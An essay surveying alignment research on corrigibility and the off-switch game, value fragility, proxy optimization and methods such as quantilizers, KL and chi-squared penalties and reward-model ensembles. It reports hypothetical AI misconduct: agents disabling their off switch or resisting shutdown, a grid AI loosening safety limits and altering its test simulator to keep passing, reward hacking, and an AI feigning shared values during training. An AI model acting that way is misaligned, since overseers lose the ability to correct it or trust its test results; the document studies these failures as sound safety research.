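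*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the person decides whether to press the off switch.

Suppose the robot thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for its owner to decide, and the owner always decides correctly, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average. The robot does better by leaving the decision to its owner because the owner's choice contains information about what the owner wants.

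The result changes if the owner sometimes makes mistakes. If the owner is equally likely to make the wrong decision about a good plan as about a bad one, waiting is better only when the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for an owner who is always right | Owner error rate at which waiting stops being better |
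|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) presents the same choice as one between trusting the agent's own belief and trusting the human to choose well. In a more general version, where the robot's belief about the plan's worth follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that

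advantage of waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here μ is the plan's expected worth, σ² is the variance of the robot's belief, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The term s is how much a one-point rise in the plan's worth increases the person's chance of allowing it, on average. The robot has more reason to wait when it is less certain and the person's decisions depend more strongly on the plan's real worth. If the person pressed the off switch at random, s would be zero and the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

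A robot is sometimes right to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. Designers also can't solve the problem by making every robot extremely uncertain, because a robot that underestimates its own knowledge chooses worse plans, and the loss grows with the number of plans available.

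This reply to the incentive argument is reasonable, since an agent that treats its objective as an estimate can count a correction as new information, just as it would with a fact. But the agent must understand how people's behaviour relates to what they want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows cases in which programmers' mistakes in specifying the range of possible objectives remove the agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey suggests looking for designs that depend on less being correct, such as one that relies only on a small module developers have checked thoroughly.

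*Human Control* (2023) gives a set of conditions under which an agent of this kind will accept shutdown, including that the person never asks for shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows what the person can observe. Suppose the owner sees plates in the bin and tells the robot to stop. If the robot thinks its owner can see only the clean worktop, it may treat the command as a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that uncertainty is necessary for a robot to leave its off switch alone when the person isn't fully rational. Its worked example assumes that the person and the robot share the same starting beliefs, which the paper describes as unlikely in practice.

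The original game also has only one decision, and the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

Errors in a robot's objective depend partly on its factual model of people, and feedback can correct only some of that model. If the robot predicts that its owner won't press the off switch and the owner does, it learns that its prediction was wrong. But it can't directly observe whether the owner pressed the switch by mistake or because the plan was bad. Two models that predict the same presses may still differ on what the owner wants.

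### Facts that get no timely feedback

Some factual errors also take a long time to detect. Suppose a self-driving car's world model predicts that a certain accident happens once in a million trips, when the true rate is once in ten thousand. The chance of completing 1,000 trips without the accident is 99.9% at the first rate and 90.5% at the second, so completing them provides almost no evidence about which rate is right.

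Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention near-failures in driving and rare economic events as cases where more data is hard to get. They also describe a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and kept driving, dragging the person along. Evidence that the car's model was wrong came only after someone had been hurt. Yudkowsky's point about irreversible harm also applies to factual errors, since a false belief that causes a large enough disaster may leave nobody to correct it.

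By contrast, people notice some errors about values quickly. The owner of the kitchen robot will complain about the missing plates at dinner, years before most cars would have a one-in-ten-thousand accident. But the robot's cameras will never show it that throwing out the plates was wrong. The robot needs the owner's complaint to learn that, and its design must use complaints to change the score.

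## How close to human values must an objective be before optimizing it is safe?

The kitchen robot can start with a poor objective because its owner will complain and its makers can use the complaint to improve the scoring. If people could no longer correct a system, it would keep whatever objective it had at that point. How bad that would be depends on how much harm a small mistake in an objective causes once a system optimizes it hard.

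In 2009, Yudkowsky argued for what researchers call value fragility, the claim that strongly optimizing slightly wrong values leads to outcomes worth little by the right ones. People care about many things, and Yudkowsky thinks that losing just one of them can sometimes make the future worthless, however well everything else goes. An AI that understood happiness but not boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. If it understood everything except the importance of consciousness, it might build a thriving civilization with nobody to enjoy it.

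Yudkowsky doesn't say that every omission would be this bad, but he has made a more general claim. If an exact definition of worthwhile happiness took up 1,000 bytes and someone began to alter it, he would expect the value of what an AI created from it to fall rapidly.

In the 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for an argument for the general claim. The closest he found was extremal Goodhart, the idea that two sets of values may agree about familiar options but disagree about the extreme ones that a hard search reaches. A top score by the wrong values would then be no evidence of how good the outcome is by the right ones, and we should expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because it needs an explanation of when and why the two sets of values stop agreeing.

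The argument also seems to prove too much, since it applies to differences between people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a perfect experience on repeat. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree on most everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. If every small difference mattered this much, most people's ideal futures would be nearly worthless to everyone else. Carlsmith thinks many people would create futures much better than that by one another's standards. If he is right, either people's values would converge after enough reflection, which nobody has shown, or some small differences do little harm.

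The AI researcher Alex Turner has described value fragility as a measure of how much a particular change to an objective changes the outcome when a particular kind of system acts on it. Fragility can differ for each kind of mistake and each kind of system, so it isn't a property of human values alone.

### Leaving something out

In Yudkowsky's examples, the objective leaves out something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this mistake mathematically. In the model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. There aren't enough resources to have a lot of every attribute, and each attribute has a minimum value. A person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes.

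"Consequences of Misaligned AI" considers a robot that optimizes a proxy objective omitting some of the attributes people value. The paper proves that if the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Suppose one of them were still above it. Even with no hostility to that attribute, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it a little and spending the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, so it would not have finished optimizing.

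Their example is a service that recommends content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of all four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The proxy is the sum of the first two attributes, because the designers find those easier to measure.

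Suppose the service starts with 3 points for each attribute in the proxy and 6 for each of the others. The table shows one route the optimization could take.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first, then does harm. The last step does the most harm, raising the proxy score by about 0.1 while lowering the true value by almost 2.

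Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under certain conditions, the eventual loss can be arbitrarily large. The conditions are roughly that any big enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth finds these conditions unsatisfactory for two reasons. First, the fall may reach the minimum before it does much harm. If the service had started with 3 points for everything, its true value would have been 12, and optimizing the proxy would have raised it to 14.1. Second, the conditions rule out any scale of value with a lowest point, although a proxy can clearly do harm on such a scale.

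Neth suggests a simpler condition. Optimizing a proxy will eventually make things worse than they are now if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. The best possible total without any diversity is 17.3, so the service that starts at 18 meets this condition and the one that starts at 12 does not. The harm from an omission therefore depends on what people stand to lose. Any world without consciousness would plausibly be worse than ours, but an objective that ignores the colour of the plates is probably fine.

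### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results also suggest a remedy, giving the robot a new proxy at regular intervals. At each update, the person works out which attributes currently matter most by dividing the true value that a little more of each would add by the amount of limited resources it would use. The new proxy contains the attributes with the highest ratios. As long as the robot stays close to the current state, any gain in the proxy is then also a gain in true value.

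In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement matter most at the start because the service has less of them. Once all four attributes reach 5, they matter equally. The person should stop the robot at that point, which in this case is the best possible state. Doing so brings the true value to 20, whereas continuing to optimize the same proxy would lower it to 14.1.

The remedy works only if the robot does not waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not interfere with the updates. A robot that wasted resources could wreck diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Neth adds that people would need to measure every attribute and its effect on true value, and that if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. He still accepts that changing a proxy can sometimes prevent it from failing.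 An objective that would be ruinous if fixed forever may be accurate enough for the next small step.

### The right values in the wrong proportions

Neth also points out that a proxy can include everything people value and still be too simple. Someone might know that two things matter without knowing how much each matters, and just add them together.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, analyse mistakes of this kind. One of their examples is an AI that buys ingredients and prepares food for a restaurant. It values both the number of meals and the satisfaction of the customers, but on a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. An AI that values both will choose a combination where it can't improve one without reducing the other. Many combinations meet that condition, and for each there is some AI that values both and prefers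 that combination. One such AI would serve as many meals as possible and leave every customer dissatisfied.

The theorem doesn't limit how wrong the proportions can be, but the size of the error matters a great deal. Suppose people care equally about meals and satisfaction, and the squares of the two quantities can add up to at most 100. The AI maximizes a weighted sum that gives meals too much weight. In the table, "values add" means true value is meals plus satisfaction, so more of one makes up for less of the other. "Values multiply" means true value is meals times satisfaction, so a restaurant with no satisfied customers is worthless however many meals it serves.

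| Weight on meals compared with satisfaction | Meals | Satisfaction | Share of best possible value if values add | Share of best possible value if values multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 7.4 | 6.7 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 2 times | 8.9 | 4.5 | 95% | 80% |
| 10 times | 9.95 | 1.0 | 77% | 20% |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 0.01 | 71% | 0.2% |

With a 10% error in the weights, the AI loses almost nothing in either case, even though it finds the exact maximum of the wrong objective. A guarantee that an AI cares about all the right things is therefore weak, because the AI could still care about one of them a thousand times too little. But a guarantee that the proportions are roughly right would help a lot here.

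Yudkowsky's examples are more like the last column. He thinks a happy civilization without consciousness would be worth nothing. If some human values combine in this way, neglecting one of them could be disastrous, but if most of them can make up for one another, the loss from neglecting one is limited.

### One bad setting in a million

An objective can also be exactly right in almost every case but badly wrong in one. Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. Of the four possible settings, people give a score of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two that make one train turn, and 0 to making both turn, which causes a crash. The AI's objective gives the same scores to the first three settings but a 1 to the last, so the AI crashes the trains.

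If developers had tested the AI by checking how often its scores differed from people's, any test that tolerated disagreement on a quarter of the settings could have let it through. With 20 switches, there are more than a million settings, and a single disagreement is still enough to lead to the worst outcome. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no setting perfect, the only test that excludes every AI whose objective is sure to lead to the worst outcome is one that allows no disagreement. If people do consider some settings perfect, the AI must also be wrong about all of them before that outcome is certain, so the test can be slightly looser.

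A similar result holds for a world that can vary continuously. Developers may require that an AI's scores differ noticeably from people's in only a tiny share of cases. However small that share is, some objective passes the test and still leads to the worst possible outcome when optimized. The proof constructs such an objective by starting with the correct values and giving a very high score to the worst outcome and the outcomes closest to it. This group of outcomes can be small enough for the objective to pass. The 2ε bound doesn't apply to this objective because the bound requires the error to be small everywhere, which developers can't confirm by checking a sample of cases.

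These theorems show that disastrous objectives can pass such tests, but not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues describe the objective with the spike as "not particularly natural" and expect most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Machine learning tends to produce simple functions, so a spike at exactly the worst outcome seems unlikely.

A simple mistake can still be dangerous, though. *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that putting a minus sign in front of a correct description of human values is a tiny change that produces the worst possible result. Developers would notice that mistake quickly, because the AI would disagree with people about nearly everything. Cross and colleagues also warn that there are many ways to measure simplicity, and that the choice of measure can make any objective seem as likely or unlikely as you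 like. To estimate the danger, researchers would need to know which mistakes actual training methods tend to produce.

### How much would people have to specify?

We can also put the question as how much information about people's values an objective must contain before optimizing it is safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) take this approach in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* for objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about.

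One example is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards it for keeping power cuts rare and for passing regular tests in a simulator. Most power cuts occur because safety equipment shuts something down, so the AI loosens the safety limits, then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. The grid now risks a catastrophic blackout. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

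An incompetent AI couldn't do this, because it would struggle to get even one change to the software accepted. Marklund and colleagues therefore compare two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about the world or people's values is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot with random controls that falls over and lies there. An agent that knows the world well but pursues a random objective is much more dangerous, because it can rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. They set a safety threshold between the amounts of value these two agents achieve, and count anything below it as a catastrophe.

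For a highly capable agent to stay above the threshold, its objective must contain at least this much information about people's values:

bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance a capable agent could have of bringing about any one particular outcome if it tried. D is a KL divergence that grows with the gap between the safety threshold and the value the agent would achieve by pursuing a random objective.

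Dividing by p accounts for the alternatives the designer needs, since a single safe outcome, even one described in detail, might turn out to be impossible. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the designer needs a list of about a million safe ones.

Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and a random objective would lead to a value of about 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective must contain at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes. That is a lot of information about what people want, but it isn't impossible to provide. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far higher. In their software example, an outcome is a complete record of what happens to the system. Each record might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need millions or billions of them.

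The theorem depends on the very strong assumption that people's opinion of one outcome reveals nothing about their opinion of any other. But an owner who objects to losing the plates on Monday will also object on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that people value equally, and argue that the requirement could remain enormous. The extension still assumes that people's opinion of one group reveals nothing about their opinion of the next. Reward models are useful because some of what they learn carries over to new cases, so the theorem does not settle how far people's values can generalize or how much that would reduce the requirement.

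The paper also has a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Even if an objective contains very little information about people's values, a limited agent may be able to use it well. The agent starts from behaviour that would be sensible without that information and is penalized for moving away from it. As long as some of the equally promising ways to behave are really better than others, some combination of objective and penalty strength will improve the result. A moderate search can use the information in the objective without finding its worst flaws. This is another existence proof, so it doesn't show how strong the penalty should be.

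### Would a learned mistake be so bad?

In 2019, the researcher Katja Grace questioned whether a small error in an AI's values would lose everything. In the usual examples, Grace noted, a person tries to write down what is valuable and forgets an entire item, such as consciousness, much as someone describing a face might forget to mention nostrils. A machine that learns from examples of faces may get many details slightly wrong, but what it learns will usually be recognizable as a face. Grace expected learned values to be much closer to the real ones than an incomplete written description would be.

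Machines' success at learning faces is good evidence that they can learn what people usually like, but weaker evidence that the things they score highest will be good. A program that generates faces is usually built to produce typical ones, which is like drawing from a base distribution. Searching for the image that a recognition program scores highest is a different task, and when Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune ran such searches on image classifiers, they got static and abstract patterns.

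John Wentworth replied to Grace that "slightly wrong" makes no sense without a measure of distance. A neural network may represent two outcomes as almost the same when a person would find them completely different. Rohin Shah answered that machine learning seems very good at learning which things are similar, and predicted that systems trained on richer data would learn roughly the human concept of a tree. Wentworth agreed about trees but didn't expect this to extend to values, and he doubted that anyone could check whether it did. They were partly answering different questions, because Shah was predicting what would probably happen and Wentworth wanted a way to verify it.

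Another reply is that training may keep an AI's values close to people's as long as its behaviour depends on those values. But if the AI only pretends to share people's values to get through training, nothing keeps its real aims from being completely different.

Grace also doubted that an AI with imperfect values would suddenly take over the world. If its influence grew gradually, people could keep correcting it, and the result would depend on whether they did so quickly enough. Companies and political movements already pursue aims that differ from what most people want, and laws and social pressure partly keep them in check. Grace thought the outcome depended on the relative size of different effects, which the fragility argument alone can't settle.

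### When a small error moves the optimum only slightly

In some mathematical cases, even unlimited optimization of a slightly wrong objective also does little harm. *Formalizing the fragility of values* mentions objectives shaped like a smooth bowl, with the best option at the bottom. A small change to the bowl moves its lowest point only a little.

Suppose a person is most comfortable at 20°C, and their comfort at temperature t is

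100 − 4 × (t − 20)²

A heating system uses the same formula, but with 20.5°C as the ideal. It will heat the room to 20.5°C, where the person's comfort is 99 out of 100. The result would be the same if the system compared every possible temperature.

Yet this objective does not have a low uniform error, since its score at 0°C is wrong by 81 points. That error doesn't matter because both the right formula and the wrong one rate 0°C as terrible, so the system will never choose it. So although a low uniform error is enough to make an objective safe, it isn't always necessary. The railway AI is right about three of its four options but rates a bad option above the good ones, which the heating system never does despite being slightly wrong about nearly every temperature.

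Carlsmith notes that an example people often use, an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips, has values so unlike ours that even mild optimization would give us almost nothing we want. An AI with slightly odd ideas of what it means to be helpful, harmless and honest might behave well under much stronger optimization. He also suggests that an AI could give some weight to how things go by other people's own standards. This might protect people from errors in the rest of its values, especially if they could get most of what they want with a small share of the available resources. The AI would still have to understand those standards correctly.

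### Can a system get one good thing without the others?

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot can trade any attribute for any other. Some alignment researchers think that real systems often can't, because the things people value tend to rise and fall together among easily reached outcomes. Washing the dishes clears the worktop, makes the kitchen more hygienic and leaves clean plates for dinner. A robot that can only wash, dry and put away will have difficulty clearing the worktop without producing the other benefits. If its objective also includes hygiene and clean plates, it will be even harder for the robot to meet that objective while ruining something else the owner wants.

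A robot that can also throw things out can clear the worktop without cleaning the plates. More capable systems will generally find more ways to achieve one thing people want without the others. On this view, the safe margin of error shrinks as systems become more capable. An objective that is accurate enough today could become dangerous when a more capable system optimizes it, even if the objective stays the same. Value learning may also improve over the same period, so the outcome depends on whether errors in the objective shrink faster than the margin does.

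Those who expect disaster from a slightly wrong objective must assume that it ranks some terrible outcome above all the good ones, and that a search will reach that outcome before people can stop it. Those who expect a good result can accept many errors in the objective, as long as they assume that the errors don't rank terrible outcomes highest or that the search won't reach such outcomes. Neither assumption follows from the size of the average error, and no experiment has yet measured how often learned values would satisfy either assumption in a system far more capable than those that trained them.

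We may not need to rely on either assumption. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* Carlsmith accepts that even minor flaws could matter in an AI that pursues long-term goals and optimizes for them extremely hard. He is less worried than Yudkowsky because he thinks developers don't need to build systems like that.

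## Can an approximate objective be used without maximizing it?

If developers can't fix the kitchen robot's reward model, they could change how the robot uses it. The robot could use the scores to find better plans without always choosing the top-scoring one. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this. Each limits the damage from a flawed score under certain assumptions, but gives up some of the benefit of an accurate one.

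### Choosing at random from the best plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to a maximizer. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The actions come from a base distribution, which might give each action the probability that a person would take it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, describes such a system as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

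The guarantee needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose a plan has probability p in the base distribution. If it falls outside the top fraction, the quantilizer never picks it. If it falls inside, the quantilizer picks it with probability p/q, because the plans in the top fraction have a total probability of q and dividing by q brings the total to 1. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so by the same reasoning as for best-of-n, if no plan's harm is negative,

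expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution

With q = 0.01, the robot picks from the top 1% of plans, and expected harm can rise at most 100-fold. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million throws out the plates, doing 1,000 points of harm, and the rest do none. The expected harm is 0.001 points for an ordinary plan and at most 0.1 for the quantilizer's choice. A robot that searched all the plans and took the highest-scoring one would throw out the plates every time, doing 1,000 points of harm. The 100-fold limit holds even if an enemy designed the scoring errors.

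It helps little when ordinary plans are often harmful. In the earlier example, one plan in 100 was terrible and the reward model scored every terrible plan above every sound one, so the top 1% of plans were all terrible. With q = 0.1, the robot would still pick a terrible plan 10% of the time.

Best-of-100 also makes no plan more than 100 times as likely, but a quantilizer gets a higher average score within that limit. The average is highest when the top 1% of plans each become 100 times as likely and the rest are dropped, which is what a quantilizer does. When scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 100 averages 2.51. Taylor showed that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

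Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. If the robot quantilizes with q = 0.1 at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of steps can become ten billion times as likely. Quantilizing once over complete ten-step plans keeps the limit at ten times, but then the robot can only do as well as the top tenth of ordinary plans.

A base distribution of human behaviour may be fairly safe. *When to Use Quantilization* argues that people who write a reward function may forget some possible failures, but should remember to penalize mistakes they often make themselves. The kitchen's owner might forget to penalize throwing out every plate, but the owner hardly ever does that.

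### What a KL penalty allows

Developers of language models more often use the KL penalty, which charges a system for moving away from its base distribution. The system maximizes

average score − β × KL divergence from the base distribution

where β sets the price of moving. At the best compromise, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that score − β × log(new probability / base probability) must be the same for every answer. Solving for the new probability gives

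new probability = base probability × e^(score/β) / constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Mathematicians call this exponential tilting. Every additional β points of score makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely, relative to the others.

Suppose 1% of the robot's plans lead to a bare kitchen and score 10, and the rest score 7. The table shows how often the robot would choose a bare kitchen at different values of β.

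| β | Relative boost to bare kitchens | Chance of choosing one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 1 | 20 times | 17% |
| 0.5 | 403 times | 80% |

A strong penalty works well here because the overestimate is only three points. But unlike a quantilizer, a KL penalty sets no fixed limit on how much more likely a plan can become. If the reward model gave bare kitchens 100 points, the robot would choose a bare kitchen almost every time, even with β at 3.

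Kwa and colleagues proved that a system can exploit this without limit when scoring errors are heavy-tailed. They describe a system that behaves normally except that it very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous scoring error. For example, suppose an ordinary answer's error has a 1/t³ chance of exceeding t points. The system raises that chance to 10/t, which adds more than 10 points to its average score.

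| Error exceeds | Ordinary chance | New chance | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |

When errors have heavy tails, the system can make the penalty arbitrarily small by giving rarer answers with larger errors, while the true quality of its answers stays about the same. This is possible because the penalty for a rare answer grows with the logarithm of its rarity, which rises more slowly than the size of the error. If the errors followed a bell curve, raising the average score by 10 standard deviations would incur a penalty of at least 50 nats.

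Kwa and colleagues proved that such systems exist and score well, but training might not produce them. They also searched for the text that the reward model Starling 7B would score highest. If 1% of a language model's outputs were the best text they found, its average score would rise by less than 0.03 points, which is very little for a KL divergence of about 13 nats. Their search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so higher-scoring ones could exist.

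Capping the score removes the heavy tail but can introduce a different error. Financial returns really are heavy-tailed, so an AI trader with capped rewards and penalties would have no incentive to account for rare, huge gains or losses.

### Charging more for unfamiliar situations

Another penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, χ², which grows with the ratio of new to old probabilities, while the KL penalty grows with the logarithm of that ratio. If a plan has become a million times as likely, the KL penalty weights its new probability by about 14, and the χ² penalty by about a million.

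*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends this penalty for proxies that work well in familiar situations. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward have correlation r in the situations a base policy encounters, and it sets no limit on how far the two may diverge elsewhere. In one simulation, self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. Higher average speed usually means shorter journeys in normal traffic, but cars trained on speed alone block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the drivers behind the blocking cars never get on.

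If gains are in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

Suppose r is 0.9. A policy that improves the proxy by 0.8 with a χ² of 1 must improve the true reward by at least (0.8 − 0.44)/0.9 = 0.4. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1.2 but χ² to 9, the subtracted term becomes 1.31, which is larger than the gain. The true reward may still have improved, but the formula no longer guarantees it.

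The penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. The usual KL penalty compares the actions two policies choose in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy by this measure, but the patient's blood sugar gradually moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize changes in how often the system reaches each situation and takes each action there.

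The table shows the median true reward in four of their five test environments. Higher numbers are better, including negative numbers closer to zero.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
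| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | not tested |

For a chatbot that writes one answer, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent, so only the type of divergence differs. With the χ² penalty, a proxy that had been disastrous became useful in every environment. In the traffic and diabetes simulations, training on the proxy with this penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only about 11%, perhaps because the best policies were very different from the base policy.

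These results are for the best penalty strength in each case, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify because they could measure the true reward. A developer with only a proxy would have to guess the strength, though in their experiments the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths. The chatbot's "true" reward was a larger reward model, and they didn't train the chatbot on it because strong enough optimization could exploit it too.

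### Pessimism when choosing an answer

Huang and colleagues use a χ² penalty to choose among answers that a language model has already written. Best-of-n can reduce the optimization pressure on the reward model only by drawing fewer answers, but their method controls that pressure with a separate setting, β.

The method sets a threshold and picks each answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. It chooses the threshold so that the average excess equals β, counting answers below the threshold as zero. Suppose four answers score 2, 4, 6 and 8. With β at 1, the threshold is 5, so the excesses are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The method then picks the top answer 75% of the time and the second-best 25% of the time. With β at 2, the threshold falls to 3.3 and the top answer's chance falls to 58%.

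If scores run from 0 to 10, no answer can become more than roughly 10/β times as likely as it was. This limit, like a quantilizer's, doesn't grow as the system draws more answers. Huang and colleagues proved that for any fixed β, quality never drops below a certain level, however many answers the system draws. With the best β, the worst-case loss is as small as any method of this kind can achieve, apart from a constant factor. They also proved that a KL penalty can't always match this, whatever its strength.

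The pessimistic method's measured gains were smaller than the theory might suggest, and it made the most difference when the reward model was poor. On school mathematics problems, with 8,192 answers to choose from and a weak reward model, best-of-n lowered a small language model's accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across the tests weren't statistically significant, and the pessimistic method benefited from a well-chosen β.

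### Consulting several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and distrust a high score when the models disagree. Suppose three models give a bare kitchen scores of 10, 10 and 4, and a tidy one 7, 8 and 7. The bare kitchen has the higher average, 8 against 7.3. But if the robot judges each kitchen by its lowest score, the tidy one wins, 7 to 4.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested groups of five reward models trained on the same comparisons but from different random starting points. With best-of-n, scoring each answer by the lowest of the five scores, or by their average minus a penalty for disagreement, prevented overoptimization even with 12,500 answers to choose from. The final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the training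 labels were wrong. The plain average didn't prevent overoptimization when the labels contained errors.

Reinforcement learning still led to some overoptimization, but adding a small KL penalty stopped it with almost no loss of performance. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimization took a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced performance.

This approach works only if the models make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks. The models had similar accuracy on ordinary data but disagreed more as optimization moved the answers away from that data. Groups of models worked better when each model was pretrained separately than when they shared pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text. But separate pretraining also takes more compute.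 *UMM-RM* (2025) describes alternatives that need less, such as giving one shared network several outputs that each produce a score.

Even the more varied groups of reward models had errors in common. Systems trained to write accurate summaries made them too short, and those trained to write good summaries made them too long. All the reward models in a group gave these summaries high scores, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

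### A rule for stopping early

Some developers stop training before further optimization of the proxy makes the system worse at the intended objective. In *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) use geometry to work out when to stop.

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's total reward is how far its point lies in that direction. If the proxy reward and the true reward point less than 90° apart, moving straight in the proxy's direction also increases the true reward.

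Eventually, the policy reaches a face of the solid and can't go any further in that direction. It can still increase the proxy reward by moving along the face, but this new direction may lower the true reward. The policy has to turn again at each further face, and the proxy reward rises more slowly after every turn.

A developer can use this slowing to decide when to stop. Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Once training moves at more than 90° − θ from the proxy's direction, it could be lowering the true reward. At that angle, the proxy reward rises at sin θ times its maximum rate per unit of distance. If θ is 30°, a developer should stop when the rate falls to half its maximum.

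In small simulated worlds with randomly generated rewards, optimizing the proxy eventually reduced the true reward in 19.3% of experiments. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving. On average, it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule has to allow for every true reward within an angle θ of the proxy, so it stops optimization as soon as any of them might fall. It also requires the developer to know θ. If the real angle is larger than the developer assumed, the system can do as badly as it would without the rule.

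### Do people maximize their values?

Alex Turner thinks many of these worries come from imagining the wrong kind of agent. He expects, for example, that he would still have a good future if a brother who cares about him imperfectly gained enormous power. That expectation would be wrong if strong optimization always ruined imperfect values.

According to Turner, people's values influence which plans they think of in the first place. People don't imagine a trillion plans for helping a brother and carry out the one they rate highest, since they can foresee that this method would favour plans that only look good.

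*Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* develops this into a general argument. If an agent aims for a high rating from an internal grader, it has a reason to exploit any flaw that raises the rating. An agent that wants clean plates has a reason to avoid plans that would trick it into thinking dirty plates are clean, because those plans would leave it with fewer clean plates. Since its values guide its search for plans, they don't need to withstand a search for their flaws.

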